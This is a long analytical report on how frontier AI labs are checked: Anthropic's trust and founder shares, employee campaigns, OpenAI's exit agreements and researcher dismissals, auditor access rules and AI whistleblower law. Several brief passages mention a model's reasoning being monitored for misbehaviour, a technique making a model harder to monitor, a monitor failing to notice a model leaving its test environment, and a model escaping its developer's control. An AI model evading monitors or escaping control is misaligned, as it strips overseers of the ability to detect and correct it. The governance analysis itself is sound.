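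Some critics object to how the trustees were chosen. Anthropic's board picked the first five, who picked their successors after consulting the company. Someone had to choose the first trustees, and only one of them remains, so the founders' direct influence has faded. But a group that appoints its own members and regularly consults the company may keep choosing people the company finds agreeable. That would be a problem on the rare occasions the trust was meant for, when trustees need to oppose the company.

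Mowshowitz complains that the trust lacks expertise in AI safety, writing that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke has held an independent office during a crisis, and Fontaine and Stubbs know national security, but no trustee has specialised in making AI systems safe since Christiano left. When executives tell the trustees that a model's safeguards are adequate, the trustees will probably have to rely on someone else's judgement. Their right to request resources might let them hire experts, which would be a good use of that right.

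For years outsiders also couldn't check what the trust could do. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because stockholders could apparently overrule it on undisclosed terms. The trust's later right to elect four directors answers part of this objection. But in October 2026 the trust agreement was still private, and so was a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can appoint. By then Anthropic had presented the trust for three years as evidence that the company would not simply follow profit. It is much harder to justify hiding the rules of a body that is supposed to reassure the public than to justify keeping a customer contract secret.

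The most important gap for safety is in how Anthropic decides to release models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI", but neither the announcement nor the lawyers' account describes a rule requiring the board to review a dangerous model before release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, despite its faults, has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's trust chooses most of the board members, who could stop a release, but executives may make the decision before the board has discussed it. Requiring board approval and notice to the trustees for any model above a stated risk level would fix much of this without giving the trust a say in ordinary business.

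### The case for founder control

Anthropic prepared special shares for its founders to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Without these shares, they would have had little protection. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes in decades for a founder taking a company public as its chief executive, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stock. With one vote per share, every donation would have reduced their voting power, but Class F lets a founder keep a say even after giving away 98% of their stock.

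The trust already protects four board seats from shareholders. The founders' vote extends that protection to the other three and lets the founders reject a takeover. It probably also prevents investors from gathering enough votes to abolish the trust. People who trust the founders more than the stock market will see this as a second safeguard. But the founders control that safeguard, and they are also the executives whom the trust is supposed to check. Each of them has billions of dollars at stake in the company, even after the promised donations.

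Investors seem willing to accept such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. This may only mean that founders of promising companies can demand better terms, and it isn't evidence that those founders keep their promises to the public.

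Voting rules also don't limit pressure from suppliers. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC bought the shares in the private sale, and five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners. Their new shares have no general vote, but suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to influence the company. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its offer to hire the staff decided the outcome.

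Anthropic has more money to fall back on than OpenAI had then. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. If the trust's directors halted an important model, the company could still pay those commitments without asking a supplier or an investor for help.

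## Employee letters and collective pressure

Anthropic's employees have a limited vote through special stock. Staff at the other labs have no vote as employees, so those who object to a decision have to persuade the executives who made it, embarrass them in public or threaten to leave.

Employee pressure worked at Google in 2018, after the company took on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google eventually abandoned the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but it quietly removed that promise from its website in February 2025.

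### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement addressed to the US government rather than their employers. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. They wrote that the leading labs could be close to automating AI research, that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

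As Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories wanted the option to slow down in case the technology advanced too fast for the people building it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify the tools for doing so. Presumably these would include ways for one country to check that another had limited its training runs.

The website displays 20 of the names first, most of them senior.

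| Employer | Names among the first 20 | Most senior |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 4 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment |
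| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
| Thinking Machines, a newer lab | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist and a co-founder of OpenAI |

Prominent people tend to be listed first, so the order is a poor guide to how all 1,171 divide among the companies. But it shows that people at the top of at least two labs gave their support.

OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement. A CNN report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), quoted OpenAI as hoping to contribute to work led by the US government "alongside other labs". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack a week earlier. The day the statement came out, Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time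 to adapt.

By September both chief executives were calling for development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The US government did less. Later that month AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, which fall far short of an international system for pacing AI.

Some people in Washington resented the researchers' growing influence on policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) cites a source close to the administration who said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that nobody saw it as a leader on policy any more. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

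The statement is weak evidence that staff can check their executives, because the executives signed it too. A check is tested only when the two sides want different things. Staff may have persuaded Amodei and Pachocki, both men may have held these views already, or some employees may have signed because their bosses had. The list of names would look the same in all three cases. The request also didn't require the labs to give up anything that day. A lab that fears losing to its rivals has good reason to want rules that slow everyone equally, so endorsing the statement was in the companies' interest as well as the public's.

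The same people could have set a better test by asking their own labs to hold back the next model for three months. Executives could have refused, and their answer would have revealed more. Schulman came closest in a personal comment, writing that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

The statement still has some use. Legislators can no longer assume that people inside the labs think worries about speed are foolish, and employees can quote it to any executive who signed it and later opposes a law that would put it into effect.

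### Greg Brockman's donations

At OpenAI, staff and a senior executive disagreed. In 2025 the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. It campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules on AI or on building data centres (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). It spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

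Brockman said he had made the donation in a personal capacity, but many employees disagreed. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

The dispute reached its peak in about six weeks. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post for employees, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), which is based on internal Slack messages. In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had never donated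 to a super PAC and that no outside political group spoke for it.

About ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly. Outsiders learned of it when *The New York Times* obtained the message and reported it on 30 September.

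Staff pressure very probably contributed, since Brockman mentioned the effect on his colleagues, but it may not have been the whole cause. The second payment, which Leading the Future had said would arrive by the end of March, was already overdue when staff met Lehane in May. By then Brockman may have had his own doubts or been responding to earlier complaints. He had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

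Some employees went further and funded a rival super PAC. Fearn (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given. Leading the Future also had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it could carry on without a second donation.

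The change in OpenAI's lobbying probably mattered more than the lost donation. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. In the weeks after employees expressed disappointment, it stopped supporting that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Later, it backed a California bill on independent auditing, though only at the last minute. Employees told Curi they had helped bring about this shift. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the labs said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

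The dispute also showed how little staff could verify, since they got an answer from their executives but depended on journalists to find out whether it was complete. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, wrote that he was happy with the 1 June post, and another researcher said employees could now show it to congressional staff. But the post did not mention that Lehane had advised on the super PAC's creation. Transformer also reported that Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group, had named OpenAI as one of four funders and said that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had funded it or any affiliate, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement.

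### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The longest-running staff campaign over military AI is at Google DeepMind's London office. It began after Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons in February 2025. It became more urgent in late April 2026, when Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, without success. OpenAI and xAI have signed similar contracts.

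Alex Turner, a researcher who has since resigned, tried to stop the deal from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposing a framework that nobody evaluated. He writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, and that the company then quietly signed.

The union drive is an attempt to replace this kind of personal appeal with a legal right to negotiate. In May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) reported that 98% of its members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition. Only union members took part, so the result says little about everyone else in the office. Their demands were unusually specific:

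- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- the return of the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Under UK rules, the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, and could extend that period, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise them.

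The talks failed. On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

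The ballot had not yet been held on 1 December. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an account sympathetic to the union, Steinhorn (2026) wrote that a win would let the union negotiate for about 1,200 people. Earlier reports put the number at around 1,000.

Even if the union wins the ballot, it may have no legal means of making Google discuss its work for the Pentagon. Google argues that staff could then negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts they work on. This looks like a serious obstacle, because the UK's compulsory procedure generally covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other subjects.

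The campaign has had more effect on employment terms. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer and union supporter, resigned publicly in October over the military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She also revealed that researchers' contracts barred them for life from criticising DeepMind. According to Steinhorn, the company is looking to amend that clause, including for people who have already signed it.

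### When pressure works

| Campaign | Addressed to | Main request | Leverage | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google's management | Leave one Pentagon contract | Thousands of signatures and several resignations | Google abandoned the contract |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | The US government | Support tools for slowing AI | Expertise and senior names | Two labs endorsed it; no international system exists |
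| OpenAI staff, 2026 | OpenAI's leaders | Distance from Leading the Future | Scarce skills and bad publicity | A public statement, and no second donation |
| Google DeepMind union drive, 2025–26 | DeepMind's management, then a public arbitration body | End military use; give staff a say over ethics | Scarce skills and a legal procedure | Military contracts continue; ballot pending |

Scarce skills give employees bargaining power, but they do not explain the difference between OpenAI and Google. The most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. DeepMind's researchers are also hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that managers worry a lot about losing them, but Google still signed with the Pentagon. Current and former employees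 told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since 2018. Both accounts can be true if a small group of top researchers holds the bargaining power, rather than the workforce as a whole.

The number of employees who take part matters for the same reason. Losing one person, even a gifted researcher, does a large company little harm unless others might follow. The 2023 letter at OpenAI worked because nearly all the staff threatened to leave together. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so the 600 who signed the open letter were less than 1% of its staff.

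Publicity makes staff harder to ignore. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees had never had very direct leverage, and that they had succeeded by making controversial projects too damaging to continue. Brockman's donations were easy to criticise in an election year, and Liguori's lifelong gagging clause was hard to defend. But publicity requires people who are willing to talk. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which may make others more careful about what they share.

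The clearest difference between the successes and the failures in 2026 is how much management had to give up. Brockman kept $25 million by agreeing with his critics, and OpenAI lost no customers. Google would have had to refuse the US military shortly after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for doing so, while competitors were signing the same kind of contract. Maven, the government contract Google gave up in 2018, is the exception that gives the DeepMind staff some hope, though Google had less to fear from refusing then.

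This is discouraging for anyone who wants staff to be the main check on a lab. Pressure seems to work best when a company loses little by giving in, but a lab loses a lot by delaying a training run or holding back a finished model. None of these four campaigns stopped a training run or a model's release.

It is also unclear whom the researchers answer to when they do succeed. Curi describes a "small cadre" whose approval companies may need before making a deal with the government. In 2026 these researchers mostly pushed OpenAI towards more regulation, but they could use the same leverage against a safety measure that threatened their own work or shares.

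The gains from a successful employee campaign may not last. Google's promise on weapons lasted less than seven years, and the employees who had won it had no way to enforce it. The DeepMind organisers are therefore asking for an ethics body and a contractual right to refuse work, which Google could not remove just by editing a website.

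## Speaking out at OpenAI: the 2024 exit agreements and the 2026 dismissals

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept a clause much like Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism, and it could take back the equity of those who refused.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its researchers partly in equity, which they earn, or "vest", over several years. Most companies let employees keep vested equity even if they leave on bad terms, but OpenAI gave itself the power to cancel it. Departing employees were asked to sign an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke their promise, could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which staff sold their shares. Because the company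 was not listed, they had few other ways to sell their equity.

The secrecy made the ban more effective, because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had signed them away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He told Sigal Samuel of Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Kelsey Piper, also of Vox, published the terms of the agreement on 17 May, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

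Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. Chief executives sign many documents without studying every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. But he was still responsible for the terms.

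Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees they would keep their equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them. Altman later said OpenAI had removed the clauses so that employees could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

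OpenAI never cancelled any equity, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the threat of cancellation could keep former employees quiet without being carried out.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of them withheld their names. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much, they wrote, because it concentrates on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked labs to commit to four principles:

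1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let them take such concerns to any of those bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
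4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed. An employee who judged this badly could publish something useful to a competitor or a criminal. The signatories partly accepted this objection, agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

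No lab appears to have adopted all four. OpenAI has moved towards the first two. It dropped the exit clauses shortly before the letter appeared, and since April 2024 it has run an "Integrity Line" that employees can use anonymously at any hour. But the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, at least at first, while the signatories wanted a direct route to the board and to outsiders.

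OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. The company also recognises their right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. This covers part of the third principle, but not the freedom to raise concerns publicly.

In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a version of the first principle by promising in its safety framework that no non-disparagement clause would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. The framework also let staff report breaches of it anonymously. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban conflicts with the first principle.

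Outsiders often cannot read other labs' rules. After OpenAI published its 2026 policy, AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. Labs have done least on the fourth principle, since none seems to have publicly promised to tolerate a leak made as a last resort.

### A dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had already dismissed researchers over what they allegedly shared with outsiders. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had dismissed two people, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team led by Sutskever and Leike.

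Aschenbrenner later gave his side. Mowshowitz summarised it in *OpenAI #8*, warning that parts might be missing or wrong. By this account, Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. He had also written a memo about OpenAI's weak security and shared it with the board after a serious incident, for which the company reprimanded him. OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a leak.

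Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He considered this normal practice. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Two and a half years later, three more safety researchers similarly complained that OpenAI had dismissed them for contact with outsiders that they believed the company allowed.

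### Three more dismissals in October 2026

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. According to the three researchers' letter, she also coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, popularised the term.

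OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work required. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and responded to the allegations and rumours one at a time.

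Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and needed close contact with METR to build trust. The letter adds that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

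**Balesni and the other labs.** Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping this reasoning readable. The letter says he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Balesni, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

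**Wang and an executive's email.** Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, with nothing to tell them apart. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

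**The leak to The Information.** On 1 September, The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concern that the technique made the model harder to monitor. All three deny being the source and say they do not know who was. They also say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

The researchers had heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They say this assumption is mistaken and that OpenAI never raised it with them, so they could not respond.

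### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company alleged "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the researchers' contributions and willingness to challenge ideas.

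OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no specifics. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports only the general explanation that OpenAI's work depends on "a high degree of trust".

An employer can have good reasons to say little about a dismissal. Details might expose the information it wants to protect, invade the former employees' privacy or weaken its position in a lawsuit. But OpenAI had already publicly accused three named people of misconduct, and readers have no way to check the accusation.

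The two sides agree on little except that the dismissals concerned information. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say that at least the ones for the investigation were still unfinished. OpenAI could largely resolve this dispute by publishing the policies that were in force in August and September, with the dates of any changes. It would not have to reveal what anyone shared.

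The researchers' evidence is also limited. What OpenAI told Korbak and Balesni is known only from their own accounts, and all three researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct as innocent. They may have broken rules they understood and left the most serious breaches out of their letter. Or senior managers may have tolerated informal contacts until the article about Astra embarrassed the company. Balesni suspects a third explanation, that someone used the information policy to remove people whose work had become inconvenient. He wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The explanation may differ among the three, and Wang's case has little in common with the other two.

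Koch, who wrote the *Fortune* commentary with two other advocates for AI whistleblowers, sees a contradiction in the timing. On 12 September Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House commitments, which included working with an outside auditor. The dismissals followed two days later. A company can want auditors to see more and still not let individual employees decide what auditors see, without contradicting itself, although the sequence looks bad. Whether OpenAI was consistent depends on the rules it had given Korbak.

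### What has happened since

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. The first fear has not come true. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

The second fear is harder to dismiss. Transluce, one of the four, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. No public evidence connects these limits with the dismissals, and OpenAI might have imposed the limits even if it had dismissed no one.

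The new agreements do make contact between staff and auditors more official. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI listing discussions with its researchers and engineers among the resources auditors may receive. But another of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish anything it learns from those discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

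This condition could protect employees by keeping careless remarks from going straight into a public report. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing remark out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence for it. The condition governs what the auditor may publish, whereas Korbak says he lost his job over what he told an auditor.

### Why unclear rules deter the work

An outside auditor knows little about a lab's systems at first and depends on employees to explain them. Suppose an auditor asks why a monitoring system failed to notice that a model had left its test environment. A useful answer may describe how an unreleased model works, which warnings staff ignored and what a colleague said in a private message. Some of this is commercially valuable and some is embarrassing, so the employee has to decide on the spot how much to say.

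If the rules are unclear, an employee's safest answer to an auditor is a short one. The auditor probably won't notice an omission, because they don't know what is missing, but an employee who says too much could lose their job and a good deal of unvested equity. So even employees who think dismissal is unlikely may keep quiet about anything the rules might forbid. The auditor's report would then be based on incomplete answers, and neither the board nor the public would know.

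The researchers say their dismissal is already having this effect on former colleagues. That is plausible, but they are not neutral, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a comparison of what auditors learned before and after October.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns does not solve the problem, because Korbak describes himself as an employee doing an assigned task, not as a whistleblower reporting misconduct. The right to report to government agencies also does not cover ordinary conversations with METR, which is a private nonprofit. Whether the law would protect someone in Korbak's position is a separate question.

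OpenAI had begun to clarify the terms for outside assessors before the dismissals. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask for the same clarity for employees, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

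### What a workable rule would specify

A lab could settle most cases in advance by attaching a short schedule to each audit contract. It would name the employees who may speak to the auditor and the people on the auditor's side who may receive information. It would also sort information by how much damage a leak could do, perhaps like this:

| Information | Example | Who may share it |
|---|---|---|
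| Needed for the audit | Records of what a model did during an incident | Anyone assigned to the audit, without asking |
| Relevant but commercially sensitive | How an unreleased model's design affects monitoring | The named contact, with written approval |
| Unrelated to the audit | Another team's business plans | Nobody |
| Dangerous in the wrong hands | Model weights or working passwords | Nobody; the auditor may inspect related systems only under the lab's security controls |

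Talks with other labs need their own schedule, because those labs are competitors. This schedule would have covered Balesni's work. Support from senior executives, which he says he had, should be in writing and state which documents he may share. Otherwise he has to rely on executives remembering a conversation as he does.

Some cases will still be doubtful, and one named person, with a deputy, should decide them in writing within a working day. That person should not run the project under investigation, since a manager whose team caused an incident has a reason to call the evidence confidential. The company should not discipline an employee who follows the written answer, even if it later regrets that answer, and a new restriction should apply only from the day staff receive it.

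A lab could still use approvals to filter what an auditor sees, so the auditor needs to know about refusals. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is a useful precedent, because Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Employees who think a refusal is hiding a danger could use the same route.

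Approvals take time, and an investigation of a live incident cannot always wait a day. Letting the assigned staff share incident records without approval would avoid much of the delay. Some delay is probably worth accepting for more sensitive material, because labs hold secrets that competitors and hostile governments want. Clear rules would also help the lab when someone does leak, since it could point to the rule they broke.

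Before dismissing an employee, a lab should first protect its information by suspending the employee's access. It can do this within minutes, which leaves time for a fair inquiry. It should then put each allegation in writing, show the employee as much of the evidence as it safely can and hear a reply before deciding. WilmerHale criticised OpenAI's old board for denying Altman such an inquiry, and the researchers make a similar complaint about the supposed board memo. OpenAI accepted the criticism on Altman's behalf, so it would be hard to justify denying its researchers the same hearing.

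The inquiry should also distinguish accidents from deliberate misuse. In US aviation, pilots who break a rule by accident and promptly report it to a programme run by NASA generally avoid a penalty, because regulators learn more from the reports than from punishing pilots. A similar rule would have protected Wang if her account is complete, but not if OpenAI had evidence that she opened the message on purpose.

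Someone outside management should review any proposed dismissal of staff who work with auditors before it takes effect. At OpenAI, the natural choice is the Safety and Security Committee. It could also tell the auditor that its contact is under investigation and make sure a replacement is available. For the October dismissals, the committee could still read the evidence in private and announce whether the three had broken a written rule, and whether their contacts with METR and other safety organisations had played any part.

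## Laws that protect AI whistleblowers

Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believe the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. Even if they are right, US law may not help them much. Whistleblower laws usually list the people a worker may safely tell, and rarely include private auditors such as METR. Most of these laws also cover only reports of illegal conduct, as the "Right to Warn" signatories complained in 2024.

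### Dangerous but legal

Few rules govern what a lab may do with a model inside its own offices, so a researcher can have strong evidence of danger without having a violation to report. By contrast, a nurse who reports false billing can point to the rule that the hospital broke.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how patchy US whistleblower protection is. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a law, but only if they work for the government. Federal law protects private-sector workers when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

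New York is an exception. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that New York's law covers a risk of significant harm to even one person. Two researchers doing the same job for the same lab can therefore have different rights if one works in Manhattan and the other in San Francisco.

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only when they reasonably believe that what they report breaks the law. It also leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour.

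### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law, but it also added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The new protection applies to "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

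Other employees can still rely on the older law, which SB 53 made more useful by giving labs new legal duties. For example, a large lab now breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety framework, and any employee can report that.

**What they may report.** Covered employees can report a breach of SB 53's disclosure rules. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if it is legal, provided it results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

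- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

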